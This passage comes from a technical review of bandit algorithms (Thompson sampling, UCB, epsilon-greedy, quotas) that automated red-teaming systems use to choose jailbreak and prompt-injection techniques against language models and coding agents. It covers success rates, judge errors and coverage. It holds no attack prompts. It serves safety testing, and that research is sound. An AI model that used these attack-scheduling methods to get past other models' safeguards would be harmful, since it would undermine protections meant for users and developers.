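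Qu and colleagues ran this selector once on each of 20 combinations of four agent programs and five language models. Across all 10,000 tests, 19.51% led to unauthorised behaviour, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%. The success rate did not rise during the runs. They measured the correlation between round number and success rate in the 13 runs where the rate varied enough. The median correlation was −0.19, and only five were positive. On average, the success rate was 0.77 percentage points lower in the second half of a run than in the first.

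They attribute the flat trend to the quotas and conclude that the selector mainly controlled coverage. Two other features probably contributed. The first is the order of the tests. While the minimum applies, kinds with high draws go first and reach 15 early, so the later tests go to the kinds that look worst. This would tend to lower the success rate towards round 36 even if Thompson sampling were ranking the kinds correctly.

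The selector also had few successes to learn from. It counted a test as a success only when the test matched one of a set of predefined patterns, while the 19.51% also includes any test in which the agent added or deleted files without being asked. Averaged over ten rounds at a time, the selector's success rate was between 1.6% and 6.5%. At 4%, a run of 500 tests has about 20 successes spread over 120 cells. Each cell gets about four tests, and after four failures from a flat prior its posterior mean is 1/6, still about four times the typical true rate. Most of the run therefore goes to correcting an overly optimistic prior. A prior such as Beta(1,24), with a mean of 4%, would have started much closer to the true rate, but four failures would hardly change it, so the selector would have been slower to move away from a failing cell.

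Qu and colleagues also compared SNARE with their earlier fixed benchmark on 12 shared combinations, where the average rates were 22.07% and 9.76%, respectively. They suggest that Thompson sampling's tendency to choose productive cells and the added check for file changes both contributed to the increase. The file check probably mattered more, because the fixed benchmark used only pattern matching, and SNARE's pattern-matching rate was no higher than 6.5% in any ten-round average. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and some of the models also differed, but it provides no evidence that Thompson sampling raised the rate.

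A fairer test would have kept the same scenarios, verdicts and quotas and replaced Thompson sampling with random selection, but Qu and colleagues don't report one. They promise sensitivity analyses of the batch size and quotas in an appendix, but it contains only implementation details.

Instead, they justify their choice of rule by citing Chapelle and Li's simulations and by arguing that UCB would abandon low-yield cells too early. In Horal and colleagues' runs, however, Thompson sampling was the rule that stopped using techniques. With a large enough constant, UCB returns to every option as that option's bonus grows. Thompson sampling has no such guarantee over a few hundred attempts, which may be why SNARE needed a minimum quota to protect its coverage.

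### More successes or more variety

The two systems described so far keep a separate record for each option. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cannot do this, because it combines about 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 techniques. Even with one technique per request, there are more than 600 million combinations, so almost none will be tried twice. The system therefore uses neural Thompson sampling, in which a small neural network predicts a combination's success rate from a numerical description of its text. A result for one combination changes the predictions for similar ones.

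For each attempt, the program draws 500 combinations at random from the full set. The network gives each of them a mean μ and a variance σ², and the program samples a score from the normal distribution with those values. It tries the combination with the highest score and updates the network with the verdict. The variance is

σ² = λ · gᵀ U⁻¹ g,

where g measures how strongly the prediction depends on each of the network's weights. The matrix U starts at λ times the identity matrix and grows with every attempt. A network with a single weight and g = 1 makes the role of λ easier to see. After n attempts, its variance is λ/(λ + n), which starts at 1 for any value of λ. With λ = 1, the variance takes nine attempts to fall to 0.1. With λ = 0.01, it falls below 0.01 after a single attempt. A small λ therefore makes the network confident very quickly, so the program exploits early.

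Zymet and colleagues compared two settings with a baseline that combines requests and techniques at random. Every run had 10,000 attempts. The cautious setting used λ = 1 on all targets, while the aggressive setting used 0.1 on Mistral 7B and 0.01 on the two Llama models. The table gives the number of successful attempts and, in brackets, how many different harmful requests they covered.

| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
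|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious setting (4,500 versus 1,552), but they came from 269 fewer distinct requests. Each of those requests accounted for more than four successes on average, compared with 1.2 for the cautious setting. The successful attacks were also more alike in the aggressive runs, where their average similarity was 0.34 to 0.35 (1 means identical in direction), compared with about 0.27 in the other runs.

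These differences are far too large to be sampling error, which is at most half a percentage point for 10,000 attempts. They might have been even larger if the program could reuse combinations that had already succeeded. Because it couldn't, the aggressive setting had to find a new combination each time, which it did mainly by changing the technique. On Llama 3 70B, its successes used 2,933 different techniques, about twice as many as the cautious setting's 1,414. Testers would therefore prefer the aggressive setting if they count techniques and the cautious setting if they count harmful requests.

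The comparison with random combination shows that learning from verdicts helps, but not how much of the gain came from Thompson sampling and how much from the network. A greedy rule with the same network might have done nearly as well. It would also have spread a parallel batch across different combinations, even if it ignored pending attempts, because each choice is made from a new random set of 500 combinations. In a space this large, two sets will almost never share their best candidate. A deterministic rule sends a whole batch to one option only when every choice has the same options, as in a library of seven or 30 techniques.

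Zymet and colleagues also tested whether a selector's training transfers between targets. They trained the network on one target and then used it for 5,000 attempts on another without further updates.

| Trained on | Used on | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% |

The transferred network did better than random combination in both directions. From Llama to Mistral, the aggressive setting nearly matched the 56.7% achieved by training on Mistral itself. From Mistral to Llama, it reached 25.4%, well below the 45.0% from training directly on Llama. These results support using an earlier target to set the starting point for a new one, as the scheduler in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does with its priors, provided that the selector can still revise its choices.

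### One attempt or ten

Ziakas and colleagues compared epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) with UCB (c = √2) on a library of ten attack styles. (AMT-X, which has 31 techniques, uses UCB1, the version of UCB that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed.) In their first test, which used 104 harmful instructions, they measured success with one attempt per instruction and with ten, counting an instruction as a success if any attempt worked.

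| Target | Epsilon-greedy, one attempt | UCB, one attempt | Epsilon-greedy, ten attempts | UCB, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4% | 33.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 30.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 24.0% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 29.8% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

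With one attempt per instruction, epsilon-greedy did better on five of the six targets, but with ten, UCB did better on three of the four where the results differed. A plausible reason is that UCB spreads its attempts across styles, which helps more when each instruction gets several attempts. Suppose that style A always works on 60% of instructions and never on the rest, while style B always works on 50%, independently of A. With one attempt per instruction, it is best to use A every time, which gives an expected success rate of 60%. With ten attempts, using only A still gives 60%, because repeating A after it fails achieves nothing, while five attempts with each style would give 80%.

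The data are too noisy to confirm this explanation. With 104 instructions, the difference between two success rates in the one-attempt columns has a standard error of about 6 to 7 points, so each gap is roughly one standard error. A second test by Ziakas and colleagues, on the HarmBench benchmark, does not show the same pattern. Epsilon-greedy did better than UCB on five of six targets with ten attempts per instruction and on four of six with twenty. The largest gap was on Llama 2 13B with ten attempts, where epsilon-greedy, which spreads its attempts less, reached 67.5% and UCB reached 51.0%. That gap is about 3.4 standard errors if the test used HarmBench's usual 200 standard instructions.

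Ziakas and colleagues also measured the bandit rule's own contribution by comparing epsilon-greedy with uniform random selection on Llama 3.1 8B. With an ordinary language model writing the attacks, epsilon-greedy raised the one-attempt success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. With models trained separately for each style, the rate rose only from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of three instructions out of 104. They conclude that the bandit contributed substantially overall, but a gain of three instructions could easily be chance. Selection may also matter less once every option has been improved, much as on Llama in Horal and colleagues' experiment.

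Ziakas and colleagues suggest that a tester can read a target's weaknesses from how often the selector chose each style. But in their results, UCB and epsilon-greedy used different styles most often on three of the four targets for which they report the shares. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, UCB's most-used style made up 34.7% of its attempts but only 5.7% of epsilon-greedy's. Epsilon-greedy's most-used style made up 71.3% of its attempts but only 10.3% of UCB's. At least one of these sets of shares for the same target is therefore a poor guide to its weaknesses. The two rules may also have settled on styles that work about equally well.

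### How large a comparison would need to be

The sampling errors above cover only random variation in individual verdicts. The result of an adaptive run also depends on which techniques happened to succeed early, and a longer run doesn't necessarily average this out. Suppose a rule settles on a technique with a 60% success rate in four runs out of five and on one with a 40% rate in the fifth. This alone gives its ASR a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs, while random variation in the verdicts adds a standard error of only about 3.5 points in a run of 200 attempts. For comparing two such rules, a second run with a new random seed is much more useful than doubling the length of the first.

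Even without this extra variation, 200 attempts per rule are far too few to reliably detect the differences that seem typical. A tester needs about 2,200 attempts per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference near an ASR of 85% at the 5% significance level, and about 20,000 per rule to detect a one-point difference.

Qu and colleagues paid about $1,000 in model fees for 10,000 tests of coding agents. At that price, ten runs of 500 attempts for each of four rules would cost about $2,000. Running all of them at three batch sizes would cost about $6,000 and would show directly whether Thompson sampling keeps its advantage when the other rules count their pending attempts.

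## When does the posterior mislead the selector?

Thompson sampling divides attempts according to the posterior, so it divides them badly when the posterior is wrong. The beta model assumes that every verdict is correct, that a missing verdict carries no information about the result, that each technique has one fixed success rate, and that all attempts are independent of one another. Any of these assumptions can fail in red-teaming, and more attempts don't always correct the posterior.

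### Judges that err more on some techniques

A judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some real successes, and it labels some harmless outputs as successes. If θ is a technique's true success rate, the rate that the selector observes is

θ × (true-positive rate) + (1 − θ) × (false-positive rate).

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes with either of two techniques. Technique A succeeds 30% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its failures, so its observed success rate is 27% + 3.5% = 30.5%. Technique B succeeds only 10% of the time, but its harmless outputs look alarming and the judge flags 30% of them, so its observed rate is 9% + 27% = 36%. After 100 attempts with each, a typical posterior gives B an 80% chance of being better. After 1,000 with each, that chance is above 99%, and the selector uses B for nearly every attempt even though it succeeds a third as often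 as A.

A judge does less harm if its error rates are the same for every technique. The observed success rates then keep their true order, but the gaps between them shrink because each is multiplied by the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate (Youden's J).

Horal and colleagues tested several judges for malicious code on labelled conversations. The one they chose had a precision of 0.882 (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall, or true-positive rate, of 0.750. They don't report a false-positive rate, but the balance of harmful and harmless examples in their dataset implies about 0.14, with a standard error of about 5 points because the test set had only about 60 harmless examples. J is therefore about 0.61. A gap of 0.2 between two techniques' success rates would appear as 0.12, and the selector would need about 2.7 times as many attempts to detect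 it. A technique that never worked would appear to succeed about 14% of the time.

The chosen judge was a good one for a selector. Another judge had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but by the same calculation it flagged about 45% of harmless conversations, for a J of 0.50. A general-purpose model with no special training caught 98.8% of the malicious code but also flagged roughly 85% of the harmless conversations. The chosen judge's precision of 0.882 also depends on the test set, where more than half of the examples were malicious. For a technique with a true success rate of 10%, only a little over a third of that judge's positive verdicts would be correct.

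Horal and colleagues used a separate judge for malicious explanations. On a balanced test set, it had a precision of 0.846 and a recall of 0.669, which implies a false-positive rate of 0.12. If only the judge for that type of output scored each attempt, a technique that elicited code half the time would have an observed rate of 45%, and one that elicited explanations half the time would have an observed rate of 40%.

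Error rates can also differ between techniques under a single judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four published judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from five attacks and four target models. In a subset balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, one judge's accuracy on plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a Gemma model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That attack makes many tries per request, each of which can produce a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of ten such responses 40% of the time.

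These accuracies are probably lower than a judge's accuracy over a whole run, because the human labellers saw only outputs that an earlier judge had flagged. That excludes most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. But the flagged outputs are the ones that raise a technique's posterior. Combining judges may not fix the errors, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. A jury like the one in AMT-X could share these errors.

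If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula above can run in reverse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

estimated θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Correcting with each technique's own false-positive rate recovers 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B. Correcting both with the average false-positive rate, 0.175, gives 0.18 for A and 0.26 for B, so B still leads, and by more than it did before the correction. A shared correction shifts and scales every observed rate the same way, so it cannot change their order.

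Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. He used one judge to compare two language models on biology questions, and the same algebra applies to comparing two attack techniques. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, got the direction right but overstated the lead at 15 points.

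Calibrating separately for each technique takes many human labels. In an example by Lee and colleagues, with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, getting an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled outputs. A library of 34 techniques would need about 6,800 labels, so a tester could do this only for a few leading techniques.

Having people check only the positive verdicts takes less work. For 100 attempts each with A and B, this would take about 67 checks. Removing the false positives leaves observed rates of 0.27 for A and 0.09 for B, which ranks them correctly. This works as long as the judge misses about the same share of real successes with every technique.

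*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies how to choose the best option from biased judge scores and a limited number of human audits. According to the paper, selecting on the scores alone can be "confidently wrong". Its method puts audits where they most quickly reduce uncertainty about the judge's average error for each option. Auditing only doubtful-looking verdicts introduces another bias, because those verdicts aren't typical. According to the paper, averaging such audits can give the wrong answer even with infinitely many. A tester can avoid this by auditing at known rates and weighting the results. If people check half of the doubtful verdicts and a tenth of the rest, each audited verdict counts as two in the first group and ten in the second.

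Epsilon-greedy and optimistic initialisation use the same verdicts and converge on the same wrong ranking. With two techniques and ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy would still give A 5% of the attempts. This hardly changes the number of real successes, but it gives a human auditor a continuing supply of A's outputs to check.

### Successes that come back first

The early bias towards techniques whose conversations stop at the first success can be large. Suppose such a technique has a true success rate of 20%. Of 50 attempts started together, ten succeed and return early, while the other 40 run to their last turn. If the posterior is updated when only the ten successes have returned, it is Beta(11,1), with a mean of 0.92. Thompson sampling would then select this technique over a rival known to succeed 60% of the time with a probability of 0.996. Once the 40 failures arrive, the posterior is Beta(11,41),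 with a mean of 0.21, but by then the selector may have started dozens more attempts.

The bias can also go the other way. If a program ends a conversation when the target flatly refuses, failures come back first, so a good technique looks useless early on. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, note that the direction of the bias can differ between arms, so early results may reverse their true order.

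Epsilon-greedy is equally vulnerable, since ten successes in ten finished attempts is an observed rate of 100%. Optimistic initialisation with provisional failures does better here because it counts the 40 pending attempts as failures, giving an estimate of (10 + 1)/(50 + 1) = 0.22. This is partly luck, since provisional failures make the error worse when failures return first.

The earlier argument that Thompson sampling can ignore pending attempts also no longer holds, because it requires a pending attempt to be as likely to succeed as any other attempt with that technique. If successes return sooner than failures, an attempt that is still running will probably fail, and the posterior should reflect this before the attempt finishes.

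Online advertising has a similar problem. A sale may follow an advertisement by hours or days, and a lack of sales so far could mean failure or delay. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, note that counting only the results that have arrived leaves every average stuck at 1. They divide instead by a corrected number of attempts:

estimated θ = successes so far / Σ τ(age of each attempt),

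where τ(age) is the probability that a success would have arrived by that age. Suppose 60% of successes arrive within two minutes. Two minutes after starting the 50 attempts, the selector has six successes on average. Treating the rest as failures would give 6/50 = 0.12, while the corrected estimate is 6/(50 × 0.6) = 0.20.

This method requires τ, which Vernade and colleagues assume is known and the same for every arm. A red-teamer could estimate it from the logs of earlier runs, but would need a separate curve for each technique if their conversations differ in length. Time limits can also bias the selector against slower techniques. If a limit cuts off half of the successes of a technique with θ = 0.4, its observed rate will approach 0.2, and the selector will favor a faster technique with θ = 0.3 whose successes all arrive in time.

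Lancewicki and colleagues make no assumptions about the delays. Their selector calculates an upper limit for each technique as if all its missing results were successes, and a lower limit as if they were all failures, with an extra margin for chance. It drops a technique only when that technique's upper limit is below another's lower limit. With ten successes and 40 attempts pending, the limits before the margin are 0.2 and 1, so the early successes count only as weak evidence. The selector therefore takes longer to decide, and the extra regret grows with the time needed for a fraction 1 − Δ/4 of all results to arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best technique and any other. For a gap of 0.2, that fraction is 95%. They prove that no method can do much better in general.

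If a selector has to wait for 95% of the verdicts, waiting for the whole batch adds little delay and is much simpler. A tester who wants to keep all the workers busy can instead hold back each verdict until the maximum attempt duration, say five minutes, has passed since the attempt started. Successes and failures from attempts that started at the same time then reach the selector together.

The bias may matter little in a long run. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (2022) simulates epsilon-greedy with delays that depend on the reward. The delays slowed learning, but after about 10,000 steps the average reward was no longer significantly different from that without delays. A red-teaming run of 500 attempts would end long before then. When the simulated success rates also changed with the seasons, total reward fell significantly.

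### A target that changes during testing

A target's developers may patch it during a long campaign. Horal and colleagues' final ASR fell from 34.93% in the second tournament of a competition to 12.29% in the third, which they attributed to more resilient defenders. Their attacks and selector had also changed, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the defenders, but posteriors from the second tournament would have been a poor guide to the third.

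Old successes can keep a technique's posterior high long after a patch. Suppose technique A succeeded in 60 of the last 100 attempts and a patch then cuts its success rate to 10%. It would take about 67 more attempts for A's posterior mean to fall below 0.4. If another technique with a 40% success rate was available throughout, the selector would get about 20 fewer successes by using A for those attempts.

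Discounting gives older verdicts less weight. Before adding each new verdict, the program multiplies every technique's success and failure counts by a number γ slightly below 1, so a verdict from m attempts ago has a weight of γ^m. With γ = 0.98, the total weight of all verdicts never exceeds 50, and A's posterior mean falls below 0.4 after about 23 attempts instead of 67. A window is a cruder method that keeps only the latest results, such as the last 200.

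*Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) uses normal distributions with discounted counts instead of beta posteriors. The spread of a technique's draws shrinks when the selector uses that technique and grows when it doesn't, up to a fixed maximum, so neglected techniques get another chance to be selected. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes a similar version of UCB that discounts both the observed rate and the bonus.

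Forgetting old results discards useful evidence if the target hasn't changed. With γ = 0.98, ten failures count for only 1.3 after another 100 attempts, so the selector will start retrying techniques that failed repeatedly. The discounted counts would total about 50 attempts, or about 1.5 per technique in a library of 34. For a few hundred attempts on a frozen model, γ should be 1. If the tester knows when a new version arrives, it is better to reduce the old counts once, at that point, and use them as a weak prior.

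It also matters whether a technique's success rate changes because the selector uses it. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) proposes a form of Thompson sampling for both "rested" bandits, in which an arm changes only when used, and "restless" bandits, in which arms change regardless. A patch is a restless change. A defence that learns to block frequent attacks would be closer to the rested case, and the technique the selector used most would become less effective as a result.

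Epsilon-greedy has a small advantage here because it never stops trying the other techniques. With three techniques and ε = 0.1, each of the two that aren't leading gets about 17 of every 500 attempts. But epsilon-greedy still needs to discount old results. If technique C failed 100 times before an update and now succeeds 80% of the time, those 17 attempts raise its observed rate only to about 11%. If the observed rate were based on only the last 200 attempts, it would include about seven attempts with C, of which five or six would be successes.

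### Success rates that depend on the goal

Suppose technique A succeeds on 80% of attempts for one category of harmful goal and 10% for another, while technique B succeeds on 40% for both. If the two categories are equally common, A averages 45% and B averages 40%. A selector with one posterior per technique will settle on A, but using A for the first category and B for the second would raise the average to 60%.

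The order of the goals also matters. If a test file lists all the second-category goals first, A will look much worse than B in the early batches. Shuffling the file prevents this.

Repeated attempts on one goal can also make the posterior too narrow. If a technique always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest, ten attempts on each of five goals give only five independent results, and the standard error of the estimated success rate is 20 points. The beta model counts all 50 attempts as independent, which would give a standard error of 6.5 points. Epsilon-greedy's estimate is just as noisy, but the false precision hurts Thompson sampling more because it uses the width of the posterior to decide how much to explore. Spreading the 50 attempts over 50 different goals solves the problem.

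A selector can keep a separate record for each combination of technique and category, as Horal and colleagues did for five of their techniques, but each record is then very short. A hierarchical model shares evidence across these records. Suppose a technique has succeeded in about 30% of its attempts elsewhere and in both of its two attempts in a new category. With a flat prior, its estimated rate in the new category is 0.75. With a Beta(3,7) prior, which gives the 30% the weight of ten attempts, the two successes produce Beta(5,7), with a mean of 0.42. As verdicts accumulate, the category's own record outweighs the prior. Contextual models predict success from features of the goal and the technique, as in the neural version of Thompson sampling that Zymet and colleagues used.

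Pooling results also works for related techniques. If several variants of one technique have failed repeatedly, the next variant will probably fail too, but a selector with separate beta posteriors still starts it at Beta(1,1). Starting it at Beta(1,4) instead would cut its probability of being selected over a leader that succeeds 60% of the time from 0.4 to 0.026. Epsilon-greedy can use the same pooled estimates for its greedy choices.

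### Too few batches to correct a bad prior

Pooling can mislead the selector when a technique performs differently from those it is pooled with. Suppose a variant succeeds 70% of the time, the leader succeeds 50% of the time, and each batch has 50 attempts. If pooling starts the variant at Beta(1,4), its selection probability is 0.0625, so it gets about three attempts in the first batch. If two of them succeed, it gets about 11 in the second batch, and if eight of those succeed, it gets about 38 in the third. The selector recovers from this prior within three batches, but a run with only two would miss most of the benefit.

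The selector may never correct a more confident prior. If the variant starts at Beta(2,18), its selection probability is about 0.00004, so Thompson sampling would almost certainly not try it in a run of 500 attempts. Epsilon-greedy with these two techniques and ε = 0.1 would try it two or three times per batch whatever the prior. The tester can give Thompson sampling the same protection by reserving a few attempts in each batch for randomly chosen techniques, or by limiting any prior from earlier targets to the weight of a few attempts.

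## Does a rule that seeks successes miss other techniques that work?

In the earlier library of three techniques, a run that used only the best one would have zero regret. The target is vulnerable to all three, but the run would record successes with only one, so its coverage would be one third.

Regret is a suitable measure for a tester who wants as many successes as possible, as in the competition that Horal and colleagues entered. A tester may instead want to identify the single best technique, for instance to use it as a quick check on each new version of a model. Only the final choice matters then, and earlier failures do no harm beyond using up attempts. A tester may also want to find every technique that works, but regret does not measure how many of them have been found.

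Robustness testing often needs the full list, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis put this as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best attacker limited to class c of their taxonomy. Then

min R_c over the tested classes ≥ min R_c over all classes,

so a test that leaves out the weakest class makes the target look more robust than it is. They cite measurements by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, survival fell to 36%. The general attacker evidently hadn't made full use of that technique.

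Damianakis and Psounis also argue that developers reuse successful attacks as training data. In an experiment they cite, developers trained a model on extra attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on their own more varied attacks, so they have not shown how much wider coverage helps.

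### Coverage and success rates in two systems

ASPIRE, the system by He and colleagues, has one language-model expert that looks for new vulnerabilities and another that develops promising ones. The researchers count each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment with at least one success as a unique vulnerability. They ran the system with each expert alone and with both.

| Version | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
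|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both experts | 52.4% | 96 |

Of the two single-expert versions, the exploit-only one had the higher ASR but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. The ASR gap could easily be chance. With eight tests a round, eight rounds and one run in each of seven environments, each version would make at most 448 tests, so the standard error of the 5.5-point difference is at least 3.3 points. The gap in vulnerabilities is much too large to be chance, but the design partly caused it. The exploit-only version could use only the candidates that the system had identified before testing began, a restriction that a bandit rule doesn't have. The version with both experts may also have led partly because two experts can propose 16 tests a round instead of eight.

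The two measures can also disagree about defences. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, a defence called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's ASR from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another called MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. Yet MELON removed 18 of the 96 unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12. (MELON did lower the ASR by about seven points on a second benchmark, and a difference of six vulnerabilities is small.)

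Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage as the fraction of their taxonomy's 6 classes, 34 techniques or 132 sub-techniques with at least one success against a given target. A language model labels each successful attack from its text alone, without access to the intended technique. They compared two search strategies on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The first strategy starts from a strong ready-made attack and keeps rewriting it. The second tries that attack once, then tries every sub-technique and refines those that fail.

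| Strategy | Scenarios with a success | Techniques covered after 100 attempts | Techniques covered after 529 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining one strong attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| Sweep, then refinement | 42.9% | 24 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

The sweep covered more techniques even though it succeeded in about 230 fewer scenarios. Both strategies stopped at the first success in each scenario. This probably understates the sweep's coverage, because the sweep often stopped before trying the sub-techniques late in its order.

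The sweep has a built-in advantage, because the same taxonomy guides the search and defines the score. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also used two text-comparison models, without the taxonomy, to measure how different the successful texts were. The sweep's successes were more varied than those of three rival systems on the scenarios that the ready-made attack had failed to break. Over all scenarios, however, one rival matched the sweep on one model and beat it on the other.

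Refinement also depends on having a strong attack to start from. On a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, the same starting attack broke none. Refining it broke 12, compared with 14 for the sweep. That difference is too small to show that the sweep is better, but refinement clearly lost its large advantage.

These results show that successes and coverage can diverge, but not how far they would diverge under Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy, which neither system used. Calculating how many attempts each rule would give a weak technique helps estimate that.

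### The attempts that a weak technique needs

Suppose a technique succeeds 5% of the time. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.95^n, which drops below 5% at n = 59. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one success therefore needs 59 attempts with that technique. If the selector gives it only 1% of the attempts, each attempt in the run has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of being a success with it, and the run needs

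ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 6,000 attempts.

A run of 500 attempts would have only a 22% chance of finding a success.

Epsilon-greedy gives each technique at least ε/K of the attempts in expectation, whatever the verdicts are. With ten techniques and ε = 0.1, that is the 1% in this example. This minimum shrinks as the library grows. With 34 techniques, it is 0.29%, and the run would need about 20,000 attempts.

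Thompson sampling doesn't guarantee each technique a minimum share of attempts. Suppose the leading technique's posterior has narrowed around 0.6, and a weak technique starts from a flat prior and keeps failing. After m failures, the weak technique's posterior is Beta(1, m + 1), and a draw from it exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4^(m+1). If verdicts arrive immediately, the average wait for its next attempt is 2.5^(m+1) attempts, so each wait is 2.5 times as long as the last. On average, the weak technique gets its first six tries within about 400 attempts of the run, and its seventh takes about 600 more.

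Thompson sampling would therefore give this technique about six attempts in a run of 500, and eight or nine in a run of 6,000. A rough calculation with nine such weak techniques instead of one gives nearly the same counts. Epsilon-greedy's random picks would give it an average of 5 attempts in the shorter run and 60 in the longer one. In the run of 500, the two rules are about equally likely to miss the technique. In the run of 6,000, epsilon-greedy has a 95% chance of succeeding with it at least once, compared with a little over a third for Thompson sampling.

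Optimistic initialisation abandons a technique sooner than either. Against a leader at 0.6, it does so after one failure with c = 1, which leaves only a 5% chance of seeing the technique work. With c = 5, it does so after four failures, and the chance is still only 19%.

Large batches improve Thompson sampling's coverage of techniques but reduce the number of successes. If ten techniques have equal priors and the first batch has 250 attempts, each technique gets about 25 attempts before any verdict updates its prior. A technique with a 5% success rate then has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. In a serial run of 250 attempts, the same technique would get only about five attempts.

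### Quotas

A tester can guarantee each technique a minimum share of the attempts. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) studies selectors that must give each arm, or option, at least a preset fraction of the attempts at all times. Its method works with any learning rule. Before each choice, a program can check whether any technique has fallen too far behind its quota. If one has, the program uses that technique. Otherwise, the learning rule decides.

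This suits parallel testing because the check depends only on how many attempts the program has started, so it can run within a batch without any verdicts. It is also stricter than epsilon-greedy's guarantee. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) distinguishes a minimum rate that holds only in expectation, as epsilon-greedy's does, from one that holds at every point in a run. With 34 techniques, ε = 0.1 and 500 attempts, each technique gets 1.5 random picks on average but has a 23% chance of getting none. The random picks would miss seven or eight of the 33 techniques that aren't leading, on average.

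The budget limits how large a quota each technique can have. Giving all 34 techniques 59 attempts each would take about 2,000 attempts. With 500, the largest equal quota is 14 per technique. That gives a 96% chance of at least one success for a technique that works 20% of the time, but only a 51% chance for one that works 5% of the time.

A maximum makes the selector try other techniques once the leading one has reached its limit. SNARE uses both a minimum and a maximum, which left its selector little freedom to favour productive tests. A maximum doesn't guarantee that the freed attempts will go to neglected techniques, because the next most successful one may get most of them.

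### Removing what has already succeeded

Under a quota, the program keeps trying a technique after it has worked. If the tester only needs one success per technique, the program can drop each technique once it succeeds and use the remaining attempts on the others. Once every technique has succeeded, the program can return to the leading technique to collect more successes.

The next table compares this with the other approaches for ten techniques, one with a success rate of 60% and nine with 5%. It assumes 500 attempts, immediate and correct verdicts, and a selector that has already identified the best technique.

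| Method | Expected successes | Expected techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| Leader every time | 300 | 1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 275 | 3.0 |
| At least 25 attempts each, the rest to the leader | 176 | 7.5 |
| Equal division | 53 | 9.3 |
| Remove each technique at its first success, then return to the leader | 201 | 10.0 |

Removal does better than the quota on both measures because a technique with a 5% success rate needs only 20 attempts on average to succeed once. Some techniques succeed much sooner, and the program can give their unused attempts to those that take longer. Getting one success from each of the ten techniques takes about 182 attempts on average, which leaves about 318 for the leader.

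These results would be worse if some techniques never worked, because the program would keep trying them. A limit of 59 attempts per technique solves this, although each technique that never works would then use all 59. False positives also do more harm here than in ordinary bandit selection. If the judge mistook 14% of failures for successes, the program would mark a useless technique as working after about seven attempts on average and never test it again. Having a person check the first success, or requiring a second one, is therefore worthwhile.

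The program can't remove a technique until the batch's verdicts return, so it should also limit each technique's attempts per batch. A technique that works 60% of the time already has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

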